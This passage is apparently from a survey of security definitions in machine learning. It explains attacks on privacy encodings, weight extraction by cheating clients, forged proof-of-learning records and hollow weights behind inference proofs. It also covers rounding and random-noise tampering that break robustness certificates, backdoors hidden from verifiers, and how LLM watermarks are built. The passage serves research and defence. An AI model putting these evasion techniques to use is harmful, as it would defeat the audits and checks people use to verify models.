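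InstaHide's designers replied to the main attack by saying that InstaHide was never meant to be as strong as RSA, though according to Carlini they added this disclaimer only after the break. They also noted that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, and that the attack cannot work on a single encoding. Carlini and colleagues had a second attack that works on a single encoding if the attacker has the public images. On a version of InstaHide that mixes one private image with three public ones, it identified all three public images in 69% of cases, and subtracting them left a nearly perfect copy of the private image. Mixing in more public images doesn't help against the main attack, because their average behaves more and more like simple noise.

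The designers' most substantial reply was about federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends only gradients to a central server. An attacker there would see gradients computed from the encodings, and would have to recover the encodings before trying to break them. This is a real obstacle, though *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that neither side had evaluated its work in that setting. But the reply gives up the original security argument. Huang and colleagues had argued that the protocol must be safe because even an attacker given every encoding would find them hard to break. They had also suggested that participants with weak computers could send their encodings directly to the server.

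Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that routine alterations to the images during training defeated the 2020 attack on InstaHide. Their paper, *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, then broke the altered version with a new attack.

Carlini and colleagues also defined the security game that InstaHide lacked. The attacker names two datasets that differ in a single image, receives an encoding of one of them, and has to say which one was encoded. They proved that if models trained on the encodings are even 51% accurate on ordinary data, then for some learning task an attacker has an advantage of roughly one in 3n, where n is the number of images. For 100 images that is a third of a percentage point, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The theorem doesn't rule out an encoding that meets the weaker goal of preventing attackers from reconstructing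 images, though InstaHide failed at that too.

### NeuraCrypt: a proof about a different scheme

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) knew about this attack and gave their scheme, *NeuraCrypt*, a secret key. A hospital generates a neural network with random weights and keeps it private. It cuts each X-ray into 256 patches, passes every patch through the network, adds a secret pattern that marks the patch's position, and shuffles the patches differently for each image. It then publishes the encoded X-rays with their diagnoses. Models trained on the encoded X-rays diagnosed about as well as models trained on the raw ones.

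The paper defines privacy against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows every possible image and its label. It proves that an ideal scheme meets this definition. That scheme replaces each image with a randomly chosen one that has the same label, and never uses the same replacement twice. Nobody can build it, because the hospital would need to know every possible X-ray and its correct diagnosis in advance. NeuraCrypt uses a random network instead, and its designers say that the proof doesn't cover it. To support its privacy, they relied on tests in which two of their own attacks failed.

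They also published a challenge that is close to a security game. The attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in scrambled order, and has to match each X-ray to its encoding. If the scheme is secure, the attacker should get only one match right on average. Carlini, Garg and colleagues matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine (*NeuraCrypt is not private*, 2021).

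They first trained a classifier to tell whether a raw patch and an encoded patch belonged together, using patches they had encoded with their own random networks. It was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Combining the evidence from all 256 patches produced a test for whole images that was 98% accurate. But only 2% of the resulting matches were correct, because each X-ray has a single true partner among thousands, and a 2% error rate produces hundreds of false matches.

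Encoded patches from the same position resemble one another, so the attackers could undo the shuffling. This raised the share of correct matches to about half, and repeating the steps with better alignment raised it to 100%. They could then train a copy of the hospital's secret network on the matched pairs. Each pair supplies half a million numbers and the network has roughly 30 million weights, so about 60 pairs are enough to determine the weights.

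The designers replied that the challenge was only a first step, since an attacker who already has every X-ray has no reason to attack the encodings. They added that nobody had solved their second challenge, in which the attacker has only the encodings and X-rays from elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues concede that their attack doesn't work without some of the original images. They answer that the standard game for encryption also gives the attacker the original messages, and that anyone could get an original by having an X-ray at the hospital. An attacker who matched an old X-ray would also learn the diagnosis, which the hospital publishes beside each encoding. A hospital cannot withdraw a dataset once people have copied it, so an attack found ten years later would still expose the patients.

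Most of the same designers then used the matching game to measure privacy. In *Syfer*, the attacker has 10,000 raw images and their 10,000 encodings, and the score is the number of guesses needed to find one correct pair. The average was 8,411, close to the roughly 9,999 that blind guessing would take, though diagnoses became noticeably less accurate. Yala and colleagues obtained this figure with attackers they trained themselves, so a better attacker could lower it, as with accuracy under attack in the previous section. Their threat model also excludes anyone who can have an image of their choice encoded, which a patient who comes in for a scan can nearly do.

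The pattern has since reappeared in language models. A model's KV cache holds intermediate results from the text processed so far, and some systems scramble it with secret shuffles and mixing so that the machine storing it cannot read the text. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows that when a system reuses its secret transformations, repeated text produces only a few distinct scrambled states, and an attacker can work out the transformations from the differences between them. The attacker then recovers the words by comparing the unscrambled values with a dictionary built from the public model.

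### Secure inference and the client who cheats

Unlike these encodings, secure inference protocols have a precise definition of security and a proof that the protocol meets it. A client has an input, such as a medical scan, and a company has a model. The client should learn the model's answer but nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals, and the company should learn nothing about the input.

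Fast protocols do this by splitting every value inside the network into two shares. The value 7, for example, might become 52 for the client and 56 for the company, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101. Either share alone is a random number. The two computers work through the network layer by layer, using one cryptographic tool for the weighted sums and another for the step between layers, which usually replaces negative values with zero. At the end, the company sends its shares of the scores to the client, which adds them to its own.

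The proofs for most of these protocols assume that both sides are semi-honest, meaning that they follow every instruction but may study the messages they receive. A malicious participant can send anything. The semi-honest assumption may be fair for two hospitals with a contract between them, but it is a poor one for a commercial service, where any customer can modify the client software and the weights are worth stealing.

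*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how such a customer could extract weights from the model. A hidden value is the sum of its two shares, so a customer who adds 1 to its own share also adds 1 to the value, without knowing the value and without the company noticing. Suppose the last layer computes 10 scores as weighted sums of 512 hidden values. The customer runs one query honestly, then repeats it with 1 added to the first hidden value. Each score changes by exactly the weight that connects it to that value. By doing the same for each of the other hidden values, the customer gets all 5,120 weights in the layer after 513 queries.

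The client can then work backwards through the network. If the client pushes a hidden value far below zero, the next step sets it to zero, and if the client pushes it far above zero, the step passes it on unchanged. This lets the client isolate the values it wants to study. The attack needed between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack that used only the model's answers. Hiding the scores is not enough to prevent extraction, since *SEEK* (2022) extracts weights from protocols of this type even when the service returns only a class label.

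The fix is to authenticate the client's shares with tags that the client cannot recompute for an altered share, so the company can detect the change. In *Muse*, answering a query takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in a comparable semi-honest protocol and requires 1.4 times as much communication. The preparatory phase is also heavier, but the two sides can complete it before the client has an input. That overhead seems modest for a company whose main asset is its weights. *Fusion* (2022) deals with the opposite danger, a server that cheats.

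Authentication forces the client to follow the protocol, but the client still receives the model's answers. Anyone who can extract a model from its answers alone can do so through a perfectly secure protocol, because the security definition allows the client to learn those answers. A company that wants to prevent this has to limit the queries or the detail in each answer.

### Training records that anyone could invent

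Sometimes a party needs to show that it did the work of training a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training, and checks that the result lands near the next saved weights. The verifier cannot require an exact match, because the same training run gives slightly different weights on different hardware.

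The threat model is fairly complete. The attacker has stolen the final weights, has the full training data and may modify it, and succeeds by producing a record that passes the check with less computation than honest training takes. The designers sorted the possible forgeries into types and argued that these would be hard or would take too much computation. For example, running the training backwards from the stolen weights should take at least as much computation as running it forwards. But their argument doesn't rule out strategies they didn't list.

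*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a strategy that avoids retracing the training. The attacker invents a series of intermediate weights that ends at the stolen model. For each neighbouring pair, the attacker slightly alters some training data, as one would to make an adversarial example, until a training step from the first set of weights lands within the verifier's tolerance of the second. The verifier gets the expected result when it repeats the step because the altered data do lead from one set of weights to the next, even though the model was never trained that way.

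In one version of the attack, the attacker trains honestly for a few steps and then makes a single large jump to the stolen weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) doubts that this version can work, noting that the earlier paper gave no evidence that it does. It still argues that proof-of-learning is even weaker than the first attacks had indicated.

The verifier's check shows that certain data could have produced certain changes in the weights. It doesn't show that a particular party did a given amount of computation to obtain the model, which is what people wanted to verify. A smaller tolerance would rule out some forgeries but also reject honest trainers whose hardware rounds differently.

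### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. Applied to training, it can show that a stated procedure, run on a fixed but hidden dataset, produced a particular set of weights. The proof covers every step in exact arithmetic, so a forger has no tolerance to exploit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is an attempt to make such proofs efficient enough for large language models. But if the statement allows any starting weights, a thief can start from the stolen model, train for one more step and give a valid proof of that step. The statement therefore has to fix the starting weights, for example by deriving them from a public random number.

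Proofs of inference are meant to stop a provider from charging for a large model while secretly running a small one. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the published architecture with the committed weights on the user's prompt gives that output. If the provider switches to other weights, the proof fails.

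Researchers have worked hard to reduce the computation that these proofs require. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits the model's computation into small pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs into one. The size of the final proof and the time it takes to check don't depend on the size of the model, but the provider still has to generate all the smaller proofs. According to the paper, the framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) also divides the computation, with a separate proof for each layer.

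A valid proof does not make an answer correct. If a model misreads an adversarial example, the provider can still prove the computation valid, because the model did produce that misreading. The proven statement also doesn't cover where the weights came from or whether they are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* exploits this gap with weights that make the computation trivial. In most language models, for instance, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. A provider could advertise a hundred layers, commit to weights that leave most of them idle, and truthfully prove that it ran the advertised architecture.

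An auditor can narrow the gap by testing the model under the same commitment that users will see. Each later proof then shows that an answer came from the weights the auditor tested. A user would also know how often the model is wrong on the auditor's questions, though these may be easier than the user's own.

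## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how have certified defences been attacked?

A proof that a company ran its model correctly doesn't show whether a slightly different input would have changed the answer. Certified defences compute a distance for each input and prove that no smaller change can alter the classifier's answer. Attackers have still obtained wrong answers from certified classifiers, including some that came with a certificate.

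### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an existing model, the base classifier, and classify a photograph as follows:

1. Copy the photograph many times and add fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose standard deviation, σ, the designer chooses.
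2. Run the base classifier on every copy and take the most common answer. If the vote is too close, abstain.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound, p_A, on the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer to a noisy copy, and an upper bound, p_B, on the probability of any other answer.

Their theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every image whose distance from the photograph is less than

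R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because a Gaussian quantity is less than 2.326 standard deviations above its average 99% of the time, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.5/2 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

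The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the photograph, so when an attacker alters the photograph, the whole cloud shifts. The base classifier gets at most 1% of the original cloud wrong. In the worst case, all these errors lie together in the direction of the shift, beginning 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 1.16 when σ is 0.5. A shift of exactly 1.16 moves the centre to where the errors begin, so half the copies are misclassified and the right answer loses its majority. With any smaller shift, the right answer keeps its majority.

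The argument holds for any base classifier, including a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. To support the bound of 0.99 in the example, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must receive the winning answer. Even if all of them do, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

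A failure rate of one in a thousand is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, but the designer can reduce it to one in a trillion with the same number of copies. This only lowers the maximum radius to about 3.5σ.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least that radius.

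| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 255. But an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and brightening each by one step is a change of size 1.52. Nobody would see the difference, yet it exceeds the radius of 1.16 in the worked example.

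An attacker can also do harm without changing the classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius can split the vote almost evenly, so the classifier keeps abstaining. The theorem still holds, but abstaining is a problem when a car needs to identify a road sign.

### Verifiers that examine the network itself

Smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies, and only with high probability. An exact verifier checks the original network, and its result does not depend on chance. It translates the network into equations and on-off choices, and a solver either finds an image within the permitted distance that the network classifies differently or proves that none exists. The distance is usually a limit on how much each colour value can change, as in most research on adversarial examples.

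The number of combinations of on-off choices can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative verifiers are faster because they only calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value. These ranges tend to be too wide, so the verifiers fail to certify some images on which the network is robust.

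### A wrong answer with its own certificate

The easiest way around a certificate is to change the input by more than the certified distance while keeping it natural-looking. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which does this. It penalises changes that people would notice, such as sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels or a shift in the overall colour, but doesn't cap the distance. It often softly darkens or lightens parts of the image.

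The attack, which needs the model's weights, is also designed to produce a strong certificate. It searches for a change that makes the base classifier give the same wrong answer to as many as possible of 400 noisy copies. When the answers are nearly unanimous, the smoothed classifier issues a large radius. In one example, it labelled a black swan a "hook". Excluding images on which the classifier abstained before the attack, the attack always succeeded when it could change the three colours separately, and 98.5% of the time when it could only lighten or darken.

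The next table compares the average certified radius of ordinary images with that of the attack images, which carry wrong labels.

| Images | σ | Ordinary images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
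| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, anyone who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy answer would trust the attack images more than the real ones. On ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. But the ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong answers, to save computing time, so a fuller search might do better.

The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a conservative verifier. With a cap of 8 steps per colour value, the larger models correctly classified and certified about 29% of ordinary test images, but misclassified and certified about 33% of the attack images.

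None of this contradicts the theorem. In one of Ghiasi and colleagues' examples, the original photograph has a certified radius of 0.13 and the altered one has a certified radius of 0.24 for a different answer. Both certificates can be true as long as the two images are at least 0.37 apart. A change of about a quarter of a step per colour value covers that distance on an ImageNet photograph.

The harm comes from assuming that a certified input is genuine, which the theorem does not guarantee. A certificate covers only images close to the one the classifier received, and the classifier cannot determine which image the attacker started from. Researchers have certified other sets of changes, including some based on models of human perception, but an attacker can look for a natural-looking change outside those sets too.

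### The radius as a guide for the attacker

An attacker who wants the smallest possible change can also use a true certificate. No adversarial example exists within the certified radius, so the attacker can skip searching there. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that does this. It found minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and the median change was over 10% smaller.

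Adversarial examples often exist just beyond the certified radius. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) cites tests by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet in which an attacker succeeded 17% of the time with changes of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% of the time with changes of up to twice the radius.

This attack depends on the theorem being right. If a company stopped publishing the radius, that would hinder only attackers without the weights, because anyone who has the model can run the certification procedure. Since the attack finds no adversarial examples within the certified radius, a designer who chose that radius sensibly has lost little.

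### Certificates that rounding makes false

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, whereas subtracting first gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to attack networks certified by an exact verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the permitted image that came closest to changing the network's answer. They randomly changed that image's pixels, by less than a millionth at a time, looking for a version that the real software would misclassify. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations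 of the same networks, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, also a fast one, accounted for 32 of those successes.

The earlier attack broke certificates for darkened images rather than the originals. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unaltered test images of handwritten digits. They found a misclassified image close to each original, measured the distance between the two, and then ran a verifier on the original at exactly that distance. For a small network with 100 hidden units, an exact verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%. Randomised smoothing failed on up to 21%, although its stated chance of failure was 0.1%.

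Some of these successes may depend on how the researchers measured the distance, because that calculation also involves rounding. On linear classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, their attack succeeded on up to 23% of images when they measured the distance with ordinary software, but on at most 0.16% when they used a rigorous upper bound. On linear classifiers with random weights, the success rate levelled off at about 50% with ordinary software and 5% with the upper bound. For the neural networks, they measured the distance only with ordinary software.

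The practical damage is also slight in many cases. For one of the digits, the error in the radius is in the 13th decimal place, and an attacker gains nothing useful from needing a change that much smaller. The error comes from the implementation of a correct theorem, and it hardly matters for an ordinary network.

Rounding matters much more if the attacker also built the network. In exact arithmetic, subtracting a number from x and adding it back always returns x, but on a computer it sometimes doesn't. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this discrepancy to build a classifier that takes a single pixel, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result equals the original value. The result practically always matches for noisy copies of a pixel whose value is 210/255, but only 46% of the time for noisy copies of a black pixel.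 Smoothing therefore certifies the answer 1 for every input within 1.26 of the first pixel, even though the black pixel is only 0.82 away and gets the answer 0.

The proof works only if the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap. Rounding leaves traces in the last digits that can reveal which image a copy came from, so the clouds barely overlap for a classifier that checks those digits. Voráček and Hein scaled this trick up to whole photographs. They showed that a classifier could have a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew an inspector's test images could use this to pass the inspection, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

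Their repair draws the noisy pixel value directly from a list of whole-number values, with probabilities worked out in advance to high precision, instead of adding noise to a pixel and rounding the result. In the single-pixel example, it certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, provided that the same noise was reused for every image, and certified accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for the ordinary classifiers they tested. There is therefore little reason to keep using the old method on images.

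### Exact verifiers and the network that actually runs

Exact and conservative verifiers are harder to repair. An early attack on them by Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network and caused numerical errors that made the verifier miss it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) retested that attack and found that it worked only against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which rely on an optimisation solver. Verifiers that compute ranges and account for their own rounding withstood it.

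Szász and colleagues then showed that a verifier can do its arithmetic without error and still issue a certificate that doesn't hold for the deployed network. The certificate applies to the network computed with exact arithmetic, but the chips that run the network round their results. The researchers hid a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose computed result depends on the precision, in a digit classifier and made the classifier's behaviour depend on that result. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed a backdoor of this kind when the network was to run at a different precision from the verifier.

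Matching the precision isn't enough, because the order of additions also affects the result. One of the researchers' networks, running on a graphics processor, was right 0.11% of the time when it received images one at a time and 98.11% of the time in batches of ten. Every verifier caught that network, but all of them missed a version that misbehaved only under a few unusual orders of addition. That version behaved normally in all eight set-ups the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because the orders that a complicated system might use are hard to list.

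Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries a lower and an upper bound through every step and reports the lower bound as the radius. This reduced their attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius would be simpler, but no margin is safe for every network. Szász and colleagues find that range-based methods are reliable if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed system. Their paper offers no fix for the many parallel systems that vary the order from one run to the next. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values to multiples of a fixed step large enough for the software to round the errors away, but note that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

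### Tampering with the noise

The repair for randomised smoothing needs only fair coin tosses. Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator that produces those tosses, but not with the classifier or the image. The generator may belong to a cloud provider or come with a software library. In one precedent, the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its cryptographic libraries.

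They modified the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used scientific computing library. When it produces Gaussian noise, one bit in every 64 determines whether a value is positive or negative. Their strongest attack made all the noise positive, so the noisy copies covered only one side of the cloud and could miss nearby images that the classifier got wrong. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, counting those whose predicted class stayed the same, this attack increased the certified radius at least 1.5-fold for 28%, and by up to 81-fold. A milder version, which flipped only some of the signs, increased it at least 1.5-fold for 9%, and by up to 18-fold.

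Standard checks can miss such tampering. Three of the 15 tests that NIST publishes for random number generators detected the milder version, but only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. A test of whether the noise was Gaussian detected this version with 5,000 samples, but missed a different modification that inflated some radii by up to six times.

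The theorem still holds, but it no longer applied because it requires Gaussian noise and the user's noise was not Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the noise in the form the classifier uses, with several tests and about 100,000 samples, though they found no test that reliably detected all their attacks. They also doubt that the generators cryptographers use, which are slower, would be fast enough for machine learning systems.

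Reusing noise, as Voráček and Hein do, should make a careful generator more practical, because a company would run it only once for a whole set of images. But the noise would then have to stay secret from anyone who can choose the images. The 0.1% failure rate applies to an image chosen independently of the noise, and an attacker who knew the noise could search for an image on which that sample was misleading.

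### Certification and large models

Exact verification is still limited to networks far smaller than current AI systems. The digit classifier in Szász and colleagues' 2025 tests has two convolutional layers, a layer of 100 units and an output layer. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier whose guarantees hold for a deployed network when the order of operations varies.

Randomised smoothing is better suited to large models because its theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, but it needs a lot of computation. A certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies of an input takes 100,000 runs of the model, which would take more than a day on a single machine if each run took one second. Cohen and colleagues obtained a prediction on ImageNet in 0.15 seconds using only 100 copies, but without a certified radius.

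For language models, the distance is a more basic problem, because a designer can't add Gaussian noise to a word. The designer could add it to the numbers that represent words inside the model, but replacing one word may change those numbers by more than any radius the procedure can certify. People who write jailbreaks or prompt injections can also write any text they like, so a guarantee about small changes to an existing text would not cover most of what they do.

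## What do "undetectable", "robust" and "unforgeable" mean for a watermark in AI output?

An output watermark lets a detector check whether a model wrote a given text. The terms "undetectable", "robust" and "unforgeable" each refer to a different security game, and a watermark can be secure in one game but not in another.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms:

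1. Key generation picks a secret key at random.
2. Marked generation takes the key and a prompt, and returns a response from the model that carries the watermark.
3. Detection takes the key and a text, and answers yes or no.

The detector doesn't get the prompt, because a teacher checking an essay, for example, can't know what the student typed. It therefore can't recompute the probabilities from which the model chose its words, and has to work from the text and the key alone.

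### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number settles which one it outputs. Keyed sampling replaces that random number with numbers computed from a secret key. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an influential version in 2022. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, which presents a watermark from Meta, describe Aaronson's rule as follows:

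1. Feed the key, the last few tokens and each candidate token into a pseudorandom function. It returns a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The same inputs always give the same r, but nobody without the key can tell these numbers from random ones.
2. Raise each r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token.
3. Output the token with the highest result.

Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 90% and "mild" 10%, and the function returns r = 0.5 for "cold" and r = 0.95 for "mild". The result is 0.5^(1/0.9), or 0.46, for "cold" and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, for "mild", so the model outputs "mild". An unlikely token needs a very high r to win. Averaged over all keys, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it.

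To check a text, the detector recomputes r for every token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unmarked text, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, tokens were chosen partly because their r was high, so they add more on average.

An unmarked text of 200 tokens has an expected score of 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In a marked text of the same length, if the model had two equally likely choices at every position, each r is the larger of two random numbers and adds 1.5 to the score on average. The expected score is then 300, about 7 standard deviations higher. An unmarked text reaches 300 about once in three billion times.

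Suppose only one token in ten was a free choice and the model was certain of the rest. The 180 forced tokens add 1 each, as in unmarked text, and the 20 free ones add 1.5, for a total of 210. That is only 0.7 standard deviations above the unmarked average, and nearly a quarter of unmarked texts score higher. The text would have to be 20,000 tokens long, 100 times its current length, to bring the gap back to 7 standard deviations.

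Entropy measures the amount of free choice in a text, in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens adds one bit, so the first marked text has 200 bits of entropy and the second has 20. Every watermarking scheme needs entropy, whatever cryptography it uses.

Under Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, the same preceding tokens produce the same values of r. The same prompt therefore always produces the same response, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop. Sander and colleagues avoid this by switching at random between two keys.

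### SynthID-Text and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024 and used in the company's Gemini models, keeps some true randomness through a method called tournament sampling. The model first draws several candidates, say eight, for the next token from its ordinary probabilities, and the same token may come up more than once. The key and the preceding tokens then give each candidate a pseudorandom bit. The candidates meet in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners play a second round and the two remaining candidates play a third, with new bits each round, and the model outputs the final winner. The detector recomputes the bits for each token in a text and checks whether more than half of them are 1.

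With two equally likely words and a single round, the probability that the winner's bit is 1 rises from 50% to 62.5%. If the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are identical and the tournament adds no watermark signal.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with new European rules. The company has since added the watermark to many earlier models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six of these, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the model's sampling settings. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities, and for some companies that have to check their own output.

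The limits Anthropic lists mostly follow from the arithmetic above. Short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection. Factual passages also leave few free choices. For example, only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Most code has to be exact, so the mark appears mainly in places like comments. When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, the mark can appear only in the corrections. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will.

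Anthropic also says that readers can't tell marked text from unmarked text. It cites Google DeepMind's tests, in which users rated marked and unmarked Gemini responses about equally, and people who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality. These tests are good evidence about readers, but cryptographers mean something much stronger by "undetectable".

### Four games

| Property | What the attacker gets | The attacker wins if |
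|---|---|---|
| Few false positives (soundness) | Nothing that depends on the key | The detector flags the attacker's text |
| Undetectability | Unlimited prompts to the original model and to a second one, which is either the original again or the marked version | It can tell which the second one is |
| Robustness | A marked text and a stated set of permitted edits | The detector misses the edited text |
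| Unforgeability | Marked responses to prompts of its choice, and the public key if there is one | The detector flags a text that the model did not produce |

The guarantee against false positives covers only text written independently of the key. Christ and colleagues require that any such text have a negligible chance of triggering the detector. That chance is over the choice of key, so if the detector wrongly flags a student's essay, running the detector again with the same key will give the same result. The guarantee doesn't cover text that somebody assembled from marked responses, because those responses depend on the key. That attacker belongs in the last row of the table.

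In the undetectability game, the attacker can be any efficient program and may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier responses. Aaronson's rule fails at once with a fixed key, because the attacker can repeat a prompt and see the same response every time. A one-round tournament takes more queries to detect. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" then wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "overcast", which happens 75% of the time. An attacker who asks 1,000 times will see it about 750 times from the marked model and about 500 times from the original.

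A different key might have favoured "grey", so the two words are equally likely on average over all keys. Many papers call this property distortion-freeness. It protects the quality of a single response, while undetectability covers any number of responses generated with the same key.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, concede that a watermark may not need to be undetectable, since some noticeable changes could be harmless. They argue for undetectability because nobody can measure the quality of a general-purpose model across all its uses. If a watermark is undetectable, no program can measure any loss of quality, because such a program could be used to tell watermarked output from unwatermarked output.

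Designers without a proof can still specify the attacker they assume. In *TANGO*, Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows everything about the method except the key, collects marked and unmarked texts, has their own language model, and wants to forge or remove the mark. Their watermark is for diffusion language models, which fill in words out of order. When they keyed Aaronson's rule to the preceding token, it left little signal in these models.

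### An undetectable watermark, and what it costs

In the simplest scheme Christ and colleagues describe, the model writes a complete response and feeds it into a keyed function that returns b bits. If all the bits are 0, the model sends the response. Otherwise it discards the response and writes another. The detector applies the same function and checks whether all the bits are 0.

Long responses practically never repeat, so to anyone without the key, the bits look like fresh coin tosses unrelated to what the response says. Choosing between responses by tossing coins doesn't change how often each kind of response appears, so the attacker has no change to detect.

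The false positive rate is one in 2ᵇ, and the model has to write 2ᵇ responses on average for each one it sends. A false positive rate of about one in a million therefore requires about a million responses. Changing even one word scrambles the bits and removes the mark.

The scheme leaves responses with too little entropy unmarked. If a prompt has only one possible answer, any change to that answer would reveal the watermark, and Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable scheme must leave such responses unmarked. Their simple scheme marks a response only if its entropy exceeds six times the security parameter. At a typical value of 128, the threshold is 768 bits, nearly four times the entropy of the 200-token text with a free choice at every position.

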